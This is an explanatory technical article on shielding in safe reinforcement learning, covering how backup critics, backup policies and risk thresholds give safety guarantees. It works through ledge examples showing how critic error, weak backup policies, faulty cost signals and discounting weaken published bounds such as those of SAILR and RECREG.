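# Safety guarantees in shielded reinforcement learning and the accuracy of the backup critic

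## What a shield, a backup policy and a backup critic are

Shielding is a technique in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with keeping a program from doing damage while it learns by trial and error. A shield checks each of the program's actions before it takes effect, and replaces those that look too dangerous with actions from a backup policy, whose only objective is safety. Early shields identified dangerous actions using a model of the environment that engineers wrote beforehand. Without such a model, the shield relies on a backup critic, which is a function (usually a neural network) that estimates from experience how much harm will follow an action. The shield's safety guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

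### Reinforcement learning with costs

In reinforcement learning, the learning program, called the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes the environment's state and picks an action, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses a delivery drone as its running example. The state is the drone's cell on a grid with buildings, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and the reward comes when the package arrives. Wind can push the drone into a neighbouring cell, so the same action in the same state can have different results.

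A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase total reward. The standard mathematical description of this problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start.

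A constrained MDP measures safety separately from reward. If crashes simply subtracted points from the reward, the designer would have to decide how many deliveries offset a crash. Instead, the environment returns a second number at each step, the cost, which is often 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) defines the task as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays at or below a limit.

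Both totals usually involve discounting. A cost t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the cost discount factor, is a number below 1. Reward has its own discount factor, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that designers often set the one for cost higher so that distant harm counts for more. The choice of γ matters when someone reads the total as a probability. If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of ever failing. With γ = 0.98, a 10% chance of a fall fifty steps ahead adds only 0.036 to the expected cost, which is within a limit of 0.05 that the undiscounted 0.1 would exceed.

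The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted total from each state onward. A shield needs the version for single actions, the Q-value: the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following some policy. For the safest possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · E[ min Q(s′, a′) ].

Here c(s, a) is the average immediate cost, s′ is the next state, E averages over the possible next states, and the minimum picks the least costly action a′ in each. Because the equation turns a statement about the whole future into one about a single step, a learner can learn from each step by comparing its value for (s, a) with the observed cost plus the discounted value of the next state, and shrinking the difference.

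Immediate cost alone would be a poor guide to safety. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, simulates a gas turbine in which high fuel makes a damaging vibration, called "humming", grow from step to step. The controller can lower fuel only a little at a time. Under the paper's equations, a turbine with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 0.5 receives almost the highest possible immediate reward. Yet even if the controller then cuts fuel at every step, the humming grows about sixteenfold within seven steps and crosses the damage threshold.

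### The shield's loop

The task policy, which the agent trains only to earn reward, proposes an action. The backup critic estimates the future cost of taking that action and acting safely afterwards. If the estimate is within the limit, the shield passes the action to the environment; otherwise, it sends the backup policy's action. The environment returns its new state, a reward and a cost, and the loop repeats.

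In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) call this arrangement a post-shield. Their software computes the risk from a model, but the rule is the same. Their sample code sets the limit at 0.05 over 15 steps. A pre-shield checks the actions first and gives the agent a list of permitted ones to choose from. If no action is within the limit, their pre-shield permits only the least risky ones.

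The critic judges an action on the assumption of "acting safely afterwards" because the shield can step in again at the next state. Assuming that reckless behaviour would follow would be too strict. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) explains that a critic trained on data from early, random policies rates even a cautious action as unsafe, because risky actions came after it. The paper instead trains its critic on behaviour that the critic itself already restricts. Other designs estimate the cost of following the backup policy, or the lowest cost that any policy could reach. These are different quantities, so a shield's builder has to know which one the critic is supposed to approximate.

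Replacing an unsafe action also complicates learning. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) record the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had produced it. Otherwise, they argue, the task policy may keep proposing the same unsafe action without connecting it to what followed. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend the opposite, tying the reward to the action that the shield actually executed. Under Recovery RL's relabelling, a dangerous proposal always has a harmless result, so the agent has no reason to stop making it, and removing the shield after training lets the agent carry it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) considered punishing unsafe proposals instead. They concluded that the shield must still stay on, since the final policy is not guaranteed to be free of unsafe actions.

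Protection during training is necessary for a simpler reason. An agent that learns from consequences has to experience them, so it is penalised for a crash only after crashing. On a physical machine, mistakes disrupt training even when nobody gets hurt. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that tips over a carton of milk in a fridge and cannot continue learning until a person cleans up. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, discuss data-centre cooling, where some limits must hold from the first day.

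Two simulations by Koenighofer and colleagues show that an unshielded agent can be unsafe during training and can still take risks afterwards. In one, a drone had to avoid a second drone that the shield treated as actively trying to collide. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward to the shielded agent, but it collided many times during training, while the shielded agent never did. In the other, wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest and narrowest path between buildings, so it was still taking a relatively high risk when training ended. Agents with shields that limited risk to 3% or 5% took longer routes. They also learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no shield or with a shield that allowed no risk.

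### From Simplex to learned critics

The arrangement predates its use in machine learning. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented the Simplex architecture as a way to change software in a running plant without risking a shutdown from a bug. New, unproven software runs the plant, and a simple trusted controller takes over if the plant leaves its normal operating range. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha) gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where a simpler controller, derived from the 747, could still hold it stable. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) applies the design to neural networks.

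Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning. They compute the shield before learning starts, from a coarse model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds while up to two litres a second flow in. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, well before any violation occurs. Later versions limited the probability of a violation instead of forbidding it outright, but they still needed the model.

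For many robots nobody can supply one. Srinivasan and colleagues observe that people can easily recognise a fall or a dropped object, but have trouble specifying in advance the conditions that lead to it. They therefore learn a critic from labelled failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues do the same from camera images, and also learn a backup policy. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) provides a single framework that can run with known transition probabilities, with probabilities estimated from data, or with a critic alone. The idea of pairing a learned safety function with a backup policy goes back at least to Hans and colleagues in 2008, who listed how to estimate that function's error as an open question.

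### A ledge, and a critic that is wrong about it

Suppose a robot has to pass along a ledge, fast or slow. It has a 10% chance of falling if it goes fast and a 1% chance if it goes slow. A fall costs 1 and ends the episode. Nothing can go wrong after the ledge, so the true future costs are 0.10 for going fast and 0.01 for going slow. The shield allows actions with an estimated future cost of up to 0.05, and the backup policy always goes slow.

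With an accurate critic, the shield blocks the fast action and the robot falls about ten times in a thousand passages. If the critic instead estimates the fast action's risk at 0.04, the shield allows it because the estimate is below the limit of 0.05. If speed earns more reward, the task policy will propose the fast action every time, and the robot will fall about a hundred times in a thousand passages, when the limit appears to allow at most fifty. The error is in the critic's estimate, since the shield's code compares that estimate with the limit correctly.

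How much error the shield can tolerate depends on where the limit lies. If the critic's estimate for the fast action is 0.06, it is off by 0.04, but the shield still blocks the action. An estimate of 0.06 for the slow action is too cautious and leaves the robot with no permitted way across. A small average error does not guarantee safety, because a critic can be almost exact in nearly every state and still be wrong at the ledge, and an agent seeking reward tends to find the places where a dangerous shortcut passes the check. This is why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state their bound on expected cost in terms of the critic's largest error over all states and actions.

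A shield with a model has the same weakness, since it also allows the fast action if the model estimates the risk at 4%. However, engineers can read the model and dispute its entries, while a neural network gives them only a number.

### The backup policy, the critic and the cost signal

A shield can fail even when its critic is correct. Thananjeyan and colleagues say that their shield keeps the agent out of danger if the critic is correct and the recovery policy, their name for the backup policy, lowers the risk when it acts. Both conditions assume that the cost signal marks the harm.

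A weak backup policy can make the shield refuse actions that a better one would allow. Suppose the ledge leads to an icy path, where even the safest possible behaviour falls with a probability of 3%. Without discounting, the slow action then has a future cost of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03, or just under 0.04, and the shield permits it. If the backup policy instead falls on the ice with a probability of 6%, the cost is about 0.07. With an accurate critic for this policy, the shield refuses the slow action as well, and the robot has to use a backup policy that also exceeds the limit. Hans and colleagues saw a mild form of this with a backup policy learned from only 324 recorded transitions. It kept the turbine safe, but less safe than possible, so the shield rejected actions earlier than necessary and the agent explored less.

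The case is worse when the critic estimates the lowest possible cost and the backup policy does not achieve it. The critic's estimate for the slow action is just under 0.04, which is correct as the lowest possible cost, but the robot runs a risk of 0.07. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid keeping the critic and the policy separate by having the backup policy choose the action with the lowest cost according to the critic, so a mistake in the critic is also a mistake in the backup policy. In aviation, the backup is often fixed in advance instead. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, it is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), engineers disagree about how much to verify. One school requires extensive proof for the backup controller and the switching logic, while another makes no assumptions about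 the safety of the backup controller.

A faulty cost signal is harder to notice than an inaccurate critic. If the robot on the ledge without ice has a fall sensor that misses six falls in ten, the fast action still fails 10% of the time, but the average recorded cost is 0.04. A critic that predicts the recorded cost perfectly outputs 0.04, and the shield allows the action, as it did when the critic was wrong. Comparing the critic's predictions with the logged costs would reveal the earlier error but not this one. Koenighofer and colleagues similarly note that a shield with a model can keep the agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Falls and dropped objects are among the easier harms to label, but even there somebody has to inspect the robot or keep a record independent of the sensor to learn that the labels are incomplete.

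## Deciding what the shield must guarantee

In the ledge example, the limit of 0.05 applied to both the expected cost and the probability of falling, because a fall had a cost of 1, ended the episode and was not discounted. In most environments the two quantities differ, so before any training, the builder has to decide which one the shield must limit. That decision determines what the critic has to estimate.

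### Average cost, probability of failure and the worst case

Constrained MDPs usually limit the expected discounted cost:

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d.

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and d is the limit. The critic must then estimate the Q-value of the safest possible policy. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), this form is popular partly because cost has the same structure as reward, so much of the existing theory carries over.

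A limit on average cost constrains single runs only loosely. Leaving discounting aside, a policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of runs and 200 in the other 5% has an expected cost of 10, so it meets a limit of 10, as does a steady policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every run. If cost counts seconds of mild overheating, the operator may not care which one is running. If 200 stands for a wrecked robot, the rare-disaster policy wrecks a robot in 5% of runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deliberately accept this kind of risk in PROSH. Their motivating example, a policy that tosses a coin between a harmless action and one that can break the cost limit, is safe only on average. Wachi and colleagues also list a stricter constraint, under which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. This rules out the rare-disaster policy but still allows the steady one.

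Where any violation is a disaster, the natural quantity to limit is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state:

P( sₜ is unsafe for some t ≥ 0 ) ≤ ε.

The critic must now estimate the lowest achievable probability of failure, β(s). It equals 1 in an unsafe state, and everywhere else

β(s) = minₐ E[ β(s′) ].

For a single action, the shield needs E[ β(s′) ] without the minimum. The equation has no discount factor, which makes β harder to compute. Setting β to 1 everywhere also solves the equation, so the correct β is the smallest solution. The usual method starts from 0 in all safe states and applies the equation repeatedly, approaching β from below. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step, whatever it does. It is certain to fall eventually, but after 100 rounds the estimate is only 63%. A shield that used this estimate would underestimate the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding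 for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore computes an upper bound on β, which is possible because it assumes the transition probabilities are known.

A probability limit does not account for how severe a failure is. If every step with a cost counts as unsafe, the rare-disaster policy meets ε = 0.05 and the steady policy fails in every run. Wachi and colleagues relate the two kinds of limit by showing that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected undiscounted number of unsafe steps. A builder can therefore assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and limit the expected total to 0.05, which keeps the probability of failure at or below 5%. This can be far too cautious. If the rare disaster consists of 200 unsafe steps in a row, the policy's expected total is 10, which is 200 times the limit, although it fails in only 5%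 of runs.

Forbidding violations altogether requires a statement of what the system must withstand, such as gusts up to a given strength. The designer also defines a safety margin g(s), which is negative in failure states and non-negative elsewhere. For a drone, g could be its clearance from the nearest obstacle. The requirement is

g(sₜ) ≥ 0 for every t and every listed disturbance.

The matching quantity is the Hamilton-Jacobi value, from a branch of control theory called reachability analysis:

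V(s) = max over policies, min over disturbances, min over t, of g(sₜ).

*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) calls this the "worst constraint value" over the period, with the best possible control and the worst disturbances. A value of −0.3 metres means that the worst listed gusts will drive the drone 30 centimetres into an obstacle even if it flies perfectly. The states with V ≥ 0 form the safe set, and the shield must keep the system inside it. The critic therefore estimates a margin, here in metres. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) calls a learned version an "HJ safety critic".

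The guarantee holds only under the designer's assumptions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, defines V relative to specified dynamics, actuator limits and disturbances. If the specified disturbances include gusts only up to 8 metres per second, V gives no information about a gust of 9. Specifying too broad a range of disturbances makes the shield too restrictive. On the ledge, a fall is possible at either speed, so if the disturbances include whatever causes the falls, a worst-case shield would forbid even the slow crossing, which has a 1% risk.

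### What discounting hides

With a cost discount factor of 0.995, a cost 600 steps ahead counts for about 5% of its size (0.995⁶⁰⁰). Discounting also affects some guarantees that look like plain probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) impose what they call a chance constraint on a weighted average of the probabilities of staying safe for one step, two steps and so on, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ each time. At γ = 0.995, a policy that is certain to fail at step 600 satisfies this constraint with a tolerated failure probability of 5%.

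Theorems also differ from benchmarks in that they bound the discounted cost, while benchmarks typically report the plain sum of costs in an episode. Since costs are non-negative, the plain sum is never smaller than the discounted one, so keeping the benchmark's average cost below 10 keeps the discounted average below 10 as well. However, a low discounted cost does not guarantee a low plain sum. In an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.995, a policy could incur a cost of 1 on each of the last 427 steps, for a plain sum of 427, and still have a discounted total just under 10.

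The PROSH theorem, for instance, concerns expected discounted cost, while the paper's experiments on the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium use limits of 10 and 5. To use a graph of those experiments as a test of the theorem, a reader has to check whether it plots the discounted cost or the plain sum. The plain sum can exceed the limit without refuting the theorem. If it stays below the limit, the result is stronger than the theorem guarantees, but only for the handful of training runs plotted.

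Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much a discounted limit still implies about the probability of failure. Let uₜ be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let an episode have N steps. Their condition amounts to

E[ Σ γᵗuₜ ] ≤ (ε/N) · Σ γᵗ.

Without discounting, this keeps the probability of any violation at or below ε. With discounting, the bound rises to κε, where κ is the average of 1/γᵗ over the episode. The humanoid robot takes 50 actions a second in ten-second episodes, so N = 500. For a target of ε = 1%, the bound is about 4.5% at γ = 0.995 and about 30% at γ = 0.99. Dividing the allowance ε/N by κ restores the bound to ε but makes the policy more cautious.

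Mestres and colleagues discount anyway because it worked better in practice. Constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. They also report the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, which is the figure to compare with a probability guarantee.

In the worst-case setting, discounting can change the verdict on a state. With disturbances left out, the exact equation is V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }, but repeated updates with it do not reliably settle on the right answer. The usual remedy is

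V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the result as a good approximation but not the exact value. Suppose a car is 1 metre from a barrier and, whatever it does, will be 10 centimetres inside it at the next step and stay there. The exact value of the car's current state is −0.1. With γ = 0.9 the formula gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.01, so the state counts as safe even though the crash is unavoidable. With γ = 0.99 it gives −0.089, which has the correct sign.

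El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid this by discounting the future margin itself. In the example, the value becomes −0.09, and no discount factor can make it positive. Over an unlimited horizon, however, this discounting brings the value of every safe state down to 0, so even a small error in a learned critic could misclassify a safe state. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that the approximation error of a learned value "carries no preferred sign", so rare arrangements of obstacles produce states that the critic wrongly marks as safe.

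### During training, after training and without the shield

Some guarantees, such as the PROSH bound, cover every policy the agent runs while it learns. The slack in the PROSH bound grows with critic error, so the bound can be very loose early in training, when the critic has seen little data. Even a tight bound applies to each episode separately. A 1% limit on the probability of failure per episode allows an average of up to 100 failures over 10,000 training episodes. Anyone with only one robot should calculate this total before training starts.

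Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the policies in a series of updates stay within a stated distance of the limit. Their method constrains the updates and has no shield. For a policy network with 10,000 parameters, and gradient estimates no larger than 1 per parameter, their formula requires about 41 million rollouts per update to keep the sampling error within 0.1 over 1,000 updates with 95% confidence. They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet this requirement, and that they have no tight estimate of the bias in their learned critics. Their humanoid still violated its constraints much less often than one trained without constraints, but the theorem does not explain this result.

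Other guarantees cover only the final policy. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by acting in the environment under a limit on expected cumulative cost. By their account, one guarantees safety during training and five guarantee it only after convergence. The other twelve, including some of the most widely used, have no theoretical safety guarantee.

"After convergence" usually refers to the limit of endless learning, which no real training run reaches. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) shows that its policy stays safe at all times "once converged". The convergence proof assumes a finite set of states and step sizes that shrink towards zero. It does not extend to neural networks, although tests with them showed almost no violations. The amount of prior knowledge can also affect when a guarantee starts.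 RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, is safe from the first step if the model is known. If the model is estimated, RECREG is safe with high probability after enough visits to every state and action. With a critic alone, it is safe only in the limit.

What the shield must guarantee also depends on whether it will stay on after training. A builder may want to remove it, for example because its planning is too slow for the finished product. Wagener and colleagues prove one bound for the shielded policy and another for the final policy without the shield. In their training data, every intervention ends the run with a reward of −1, so the agent learns not to propose actions that the shield would block.

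The bound without the shield equals the shielded bound plus the learner's shortfall, which is the gap between its total reward and the best achievable under these training rules. This bound is useful only if the shortfall is tiny compared with the total reward. The agent can earn up to 1 per step, so at γ = 0.995 the discounted total can reach 200. A learner that falls short by 1, or 0.5% of that maximum, would seem excellent, but its shortfall adds 1 to the bound on the failure probability, which leaves no guarantee. To add at most one percentage point of risk, the shortfall must not exceed 0.01.

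### Questions to put to a published guarantee

Readers of a published guarantee should ask which quantity it limits, over what period, under which assumptions and for which policy. The period is easy to overlook. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code allows a 5% risk of failure, and a system that took that full risk in every block of 15 steps would have a 40% chance of failing within 150 steps.

It helps to separate the assumptions a builder can check directly from those that need further evidence. A builder can tell from the cost function whether costs are non-negative. But bounding the critic's largest error over all states and actions requires further evidence, and a guarantee that depends on that error gives no usable number until someone has bounded it.

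| Guarantee | Quantity | Period | Main assumptions | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, PROSH | Expected discounted cost | Unlimited, but later costs count less | Non-negative costs; a bound on critic error | Shielded, at any point in training |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, *Probabilistic Shielding* | Probability of ever reaching an unsafe state | Unlimited | Finite environment with known transition probabilities | Shielded, during and after training |
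| Wagener and colleagues | Failure probability averaged over horizons | Unlimited, but later failures count less | Failure ends the run; backup policy safe from the start; limited one-sided Bellman error | Shielded during training; final policy without the shield |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, critic alone | Probability of ever reaching an unsafe state | Unlimited | Finite environment; danger shows within a fixed number of steps | Shielded, in the limit of endless learning |
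| Rao and colleagues | Worst-case safety margin | Unlimited | Finite environment; listed disturbances only | Final policy in the limit, with no separate shield |

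## Blocking actions by a threshold on estimated risk

Most shields with a learned critic use the same rule as the one on the ledge. If Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of the proposed action a in state s, the rule is

execute a if Q(s, a) ≤ ε; otherwise execute the backup policy's action.

Thresholding the estimated risk requires one neural network evaluation per step and works with any task policy. The safety guarantee over a whole run depends on which policy's future behaviour the critic evaluates and on how often the shield may allow a small risk.

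### Whose risk the critic estimates

SQRL (Srinivasan et al.), one of two early versions from 2020, has no separate backup policy. It draws several actions from the task policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and picks among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with this filter and about three times as often without it.

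Recovery RL, by Thananjeyan and colleagues, adds a backup policy that learns to minimise the critic's risk estimate. In most of their tasks, the backup policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the backup policy was not good enough to prevent the violation.

In both methods, the critic estimates the risk of the mixed behaviour, which is what the task policy and the shield will do together from now on. Two later methods, SAILR and RECREG, instead estimate the risk of taking the action and then following only the backup policy. This choice can completely change the outcome, even when the critic is exact.

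For example, a robot might have to cross twenty ledges in a row. At each ledge, it has a 4% risk of falling if it goes fast and no risk if it goes slowly. The task policy always proposes going fast. The critic estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy, which always goes slowly, so it correctly rates each fast crossing at 4%. With a threshold of ε = 0.05, the shield allows all twenty fast crossings, and the robot falls in 56% of runs.

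A critic for the mixed behaviour also estimates a 4% risk of falling on the last fast crossing, and the shield allows it. But at the nineteenth ledge the estimate is almost 8%, because the robot will go fast at the twentieth too. The shield blocks that crossing and, for the same reason, all the earlier ones, so the robot falls in 4% of runs.

The mixed critic has the safer result here, but it is harder to learn because its correct values change whenever the task policy changes. Those values also depend on the shield's decisions, which depend on the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL stays safe while learning a new task, but they assume an exact critic and pre-training data that cover every state and action of the new task. They also assume that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε, which excludes small, repeated risks that add up over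 a run. They state that their experiments do not rely on these assumptions.

Goodall and Belardinelli object that a mixed critic intervenes more than necessary. On the ledges, it blocks an early fast crossing because the task policy would go fast again later, even though the shield could stop it then. A critic for the backup policy avoids this, and its target changes only when the backup policy changes, but the designer then has to account separately for risks that accumulate.

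### SAILR: comparing an action with the backup policy

Wagener and colleagues do this accounting in SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement). Their shield looks at how much riskier the proposed action is than the backup policy's own choice:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ).

Here μ is the backup policy, and Q(s, μ) is the critic's average value over the actions μ would take in s. The difference A is called the advantage, although a high advantage is bad when Q measures risk. The shield intervenes if A(s, a) exceeds a threshold η.

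The difference matters when the backup policy also has a high risk of failure. In the earlier icy path example, a plain threshold blocked the slow crossing, and the backup policy then made the same crossing. In SAILR, that crossing has zero advantage, so the shield allows it. If the robot is certain to fail whatever it does, the shield allows every action, since intervening would not help.

The safety theorem needs a condition on the critic. Wagener and colleagues call an intervention rule σ-admissible if, for every safe state and every action, the critic's value lies between 0 and γ and satisfies

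Q(s, a) + σ ≥ c(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, μ) ].

The one-sided Bellman error is the smallest σ that makes this true. An exact critic for the backup policy has σ = 0, including when the backup is the safest possible policy.

The argument for safety follows one step at a time. If the shield accepts an action, its value is at most Q(s, μ) + η. If the shield intervenes, the backup policy's actions have an average value of exactly Q(s, μ). On average, then, the executed action has a value of at most Q(s, μ) + η, and the admissibility condition gives

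c(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, μ) ] ≤ Q(s, μ) + η + σ.

So one step can raise the expected risk, as the critic measures it, by at most η + σ. Summing these increases over the run, with discounting, gives the theorem:

risk of the shielded agent ≤ Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ).

The full statement also caps σ + η at 2γ, which makes no difference at ordinary discount factors. "Risk" here means the discounted failure probability, which has the weakness over long runs described earlier.

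With an exact critic and η = 0, the shielded agent is at least as safe as the backup policy, whatever the task policy proposes. The backup policy needs to be safe only from the start of a run, not from every state. With an inexact critic, the factor 1/(1 − γ) dominates the bound. At γ = 0.995 this factor is 200, so if the critic's estimate of the backup policy's risk is 0.01 and η = 0, the bound is 0.03 for σ = 0.0001 and 0.21 for σ = 0.001.

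The condition is one-sided because the proof uses only an upper bound on future risk. If the critic rates a harmless action as dangerous, the inequality still holds, and the shield blocks an action it could have allowed, which lowers reward but does not reduce safety.

Overestimating the backup policy's own risk, by contrast, can let a risky action through, because the test subtracts that risk from the action's. On the original ledge, the fast crossing has a risk of 0.10 and the backup policy's slow crossing has a risk of 0.01. With an accurate critic and η = 0.05, the test blocks the fast crossing because its advantage, 0.09, exceeds η. If the critic estimates the slow crossing's risk at 0.07, the advantage falls to 0.03 and the test allows the fast crossing.

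This critic is still admissible with σ = 0, since neither estimate is too low. The theorem stays correct because its term Q(start, μ) has risen from 0.01 to 0.07. If the overestimate lies further along the route, the values of all earlier states, including the start, must rise too. Otherwise they are lower than the value that follows them, and σ grows. A pessimistic critic therefore gives a valid but possibly weak guarantee.

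Wagener and colleagues also show that if a critic is within δ of an admissible one everywhere, σ grows by at most (1 + γ)δ, because the critic's estimate may be δ too low at one state and δ too high at the next. At γ = 0.995, a δ of 0.0001 adds about 0.04 to the bound on risk.

Planning ahead reduces σ, because each exact application of the Bellman equation, with the minimum over next actions, multiplies σ by γ. Halving σ takes seven applications at γ = 0.9 and 139 at γ = 0.995, and every application requires the true transition probabilities.

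The shield also limits the reward the agent can collect. The theorem bounds the reward lost, compared with any policy, by the learner's own shortfall plus 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the shield would have overridden that policy. At γ = 0.995, a 1% probability of being overridden allows a loss of 4 out of a maximum of 200. Among the rules that offer the greatest safety, the one that uses the safest possible backup policy, that policy's exact critic and η = 0 leaves the agent the most room to explore.

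### RECREG: a risk allowance for every step

RECREG, by Goodall and Belardinelli, accounts for how risk accumulates by setting a separate threshold εₜ for each step t. These thresholds may sum to at most ε over the whole run.

The method also handles rules that depend on the past. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps. The submarine's position does not show how long the diver has been aboard, so RECREG adds a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that change in response to events in the environment. For this rule, the automaton has 31 states, which in effect count the steps, and it enters a special state once the rule is broken.

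The method then treats each pair of environment state and automaton state as one state of a larger decision process, called the product. Breaking the rule means reaching an unsafe state of the product, so the shield can use the probability of ever reaching one. However, an environment with 1,000 states becomes a product with 31,000, and the critic has to be accurate for each of them.

A probabilistic safe set S(π, ε) contains the product states from which policy π eventually breaks the rule with a probability below ε. The set S(π, a, ε) is the same, except that the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. With π_safe as the backup policy, the shield's rule is

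execute a if sₜ is in S(π_safe, a, εₜ); otherwise execute the backup policy's action.

The backup policy learns from a cost of 1 for breaking the rule. This cost is not discounted over time, so the policy gains nothing by delaying a violation. As the backup policy improves, the safe sets grow towards the largest possible ones.

For a run of T steps, the simplest per-step allowance is ε/T. For endless runs, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest an allowance that shrinks with the square of time, εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²). With ε = 0.05, this allows a risk of 0.03 at the first step but only 0.000003 at the hundredth.

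RECREG's three modes differ in how the shield finds out whether an action belongs to the safe set:

- In the exact mode, the designer knows the transition probabilities, and an algorithm computes the safe sets before training.
- In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities by counting transitions, and the shield computes the risk within a limited horizon of H* steps. For every state and action, the estimated probability of any set of next states must be within ε′/H* of the truth. These errors can add up to ε′ over the horizon, so the shield has to hold back that much of its allowance. The number of visits required to each state and action grows with the square of H*/ε′.
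- In the model-free mode, the agent learns the risk within H* steps directly, through a chain of value tables. Each table takes the value 1 if the next step breaks the rule, and otherwise passes on the value from the table for one step later, assuming the backup policy's action. The shield compares the first table's value with εₜ.

A version for large environments replaces the tables with rollouts in a learned model.

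The two modes that learn about danger from data assume that whenever an action's eventual risk reaches εₜ, its risk within H* steps does too. A car that can no longer stop in time fits this assumption because it soon crashes. Risks that accumulate slowly may violate it. If the backup policy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each of the next 100 steps, the total risk is about 0.0001. With H* = 25, the shield counts only the risk over the first 25 steps, about 0.000025, and accepts the action under an allowance of 0.00005.

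Theorem 1 in the paper guarantees that the shielded agent's probability of ever breaking the rule is at most ε, whatever the task policy proposes. The theorem assumes that the backup policy's risk is below ε from every start state, that the allowances sum to at most ε, and that the shield checks the safe sets correctly.

In the proof, t is the last step at which the shield accepted a task action. If there is no such step, the backup policy controls the whole run, and its risk is below ε by assumption. Otherwise, the shield checked at step t that the risk for the rest of the run is below εₜ. Adding the allowances for the earlier steps, ε₀ through εₜ₋₁, gives a total of at most ε.

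The proof's total leaves out the risk from backup steps at the beginning of a run, before the shield has accepted any action. When the shield accepts an action at step i, its check covers that action and all the backup steps that follow, until it accepts another one. No check covers the initial backup steps, so only the assumption about start states limits their risk.

For example, suppose a robot has ε = 0.05, divided evenly into an allowance of 0.00005 per step over 1,000 steps. It starts on a slippery platform, where even the safest action leads to a fall with a probability of 4.9%. The shield rejects the task policy's proposal, and the backup policy steps off the platform. The backup policy would be perfectly safe from then on, but at each of the remaining 999 steps the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 0.000049, and the shield correctly accepts it. The robot falls in 9.4%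 of runs, even though every assumption of the theorem holds.

Such starts are not unusual. With this allowance, any start state whose lowest achievable risk lies between 0.00005 and 0.05 can satisfy the theorem's assumption, but no action in it passes the check, so the run has to begin on the backup policy.

The bound that does hold is

probability of a violation ≤ backup policy's risk at the start + sum of the allowances,

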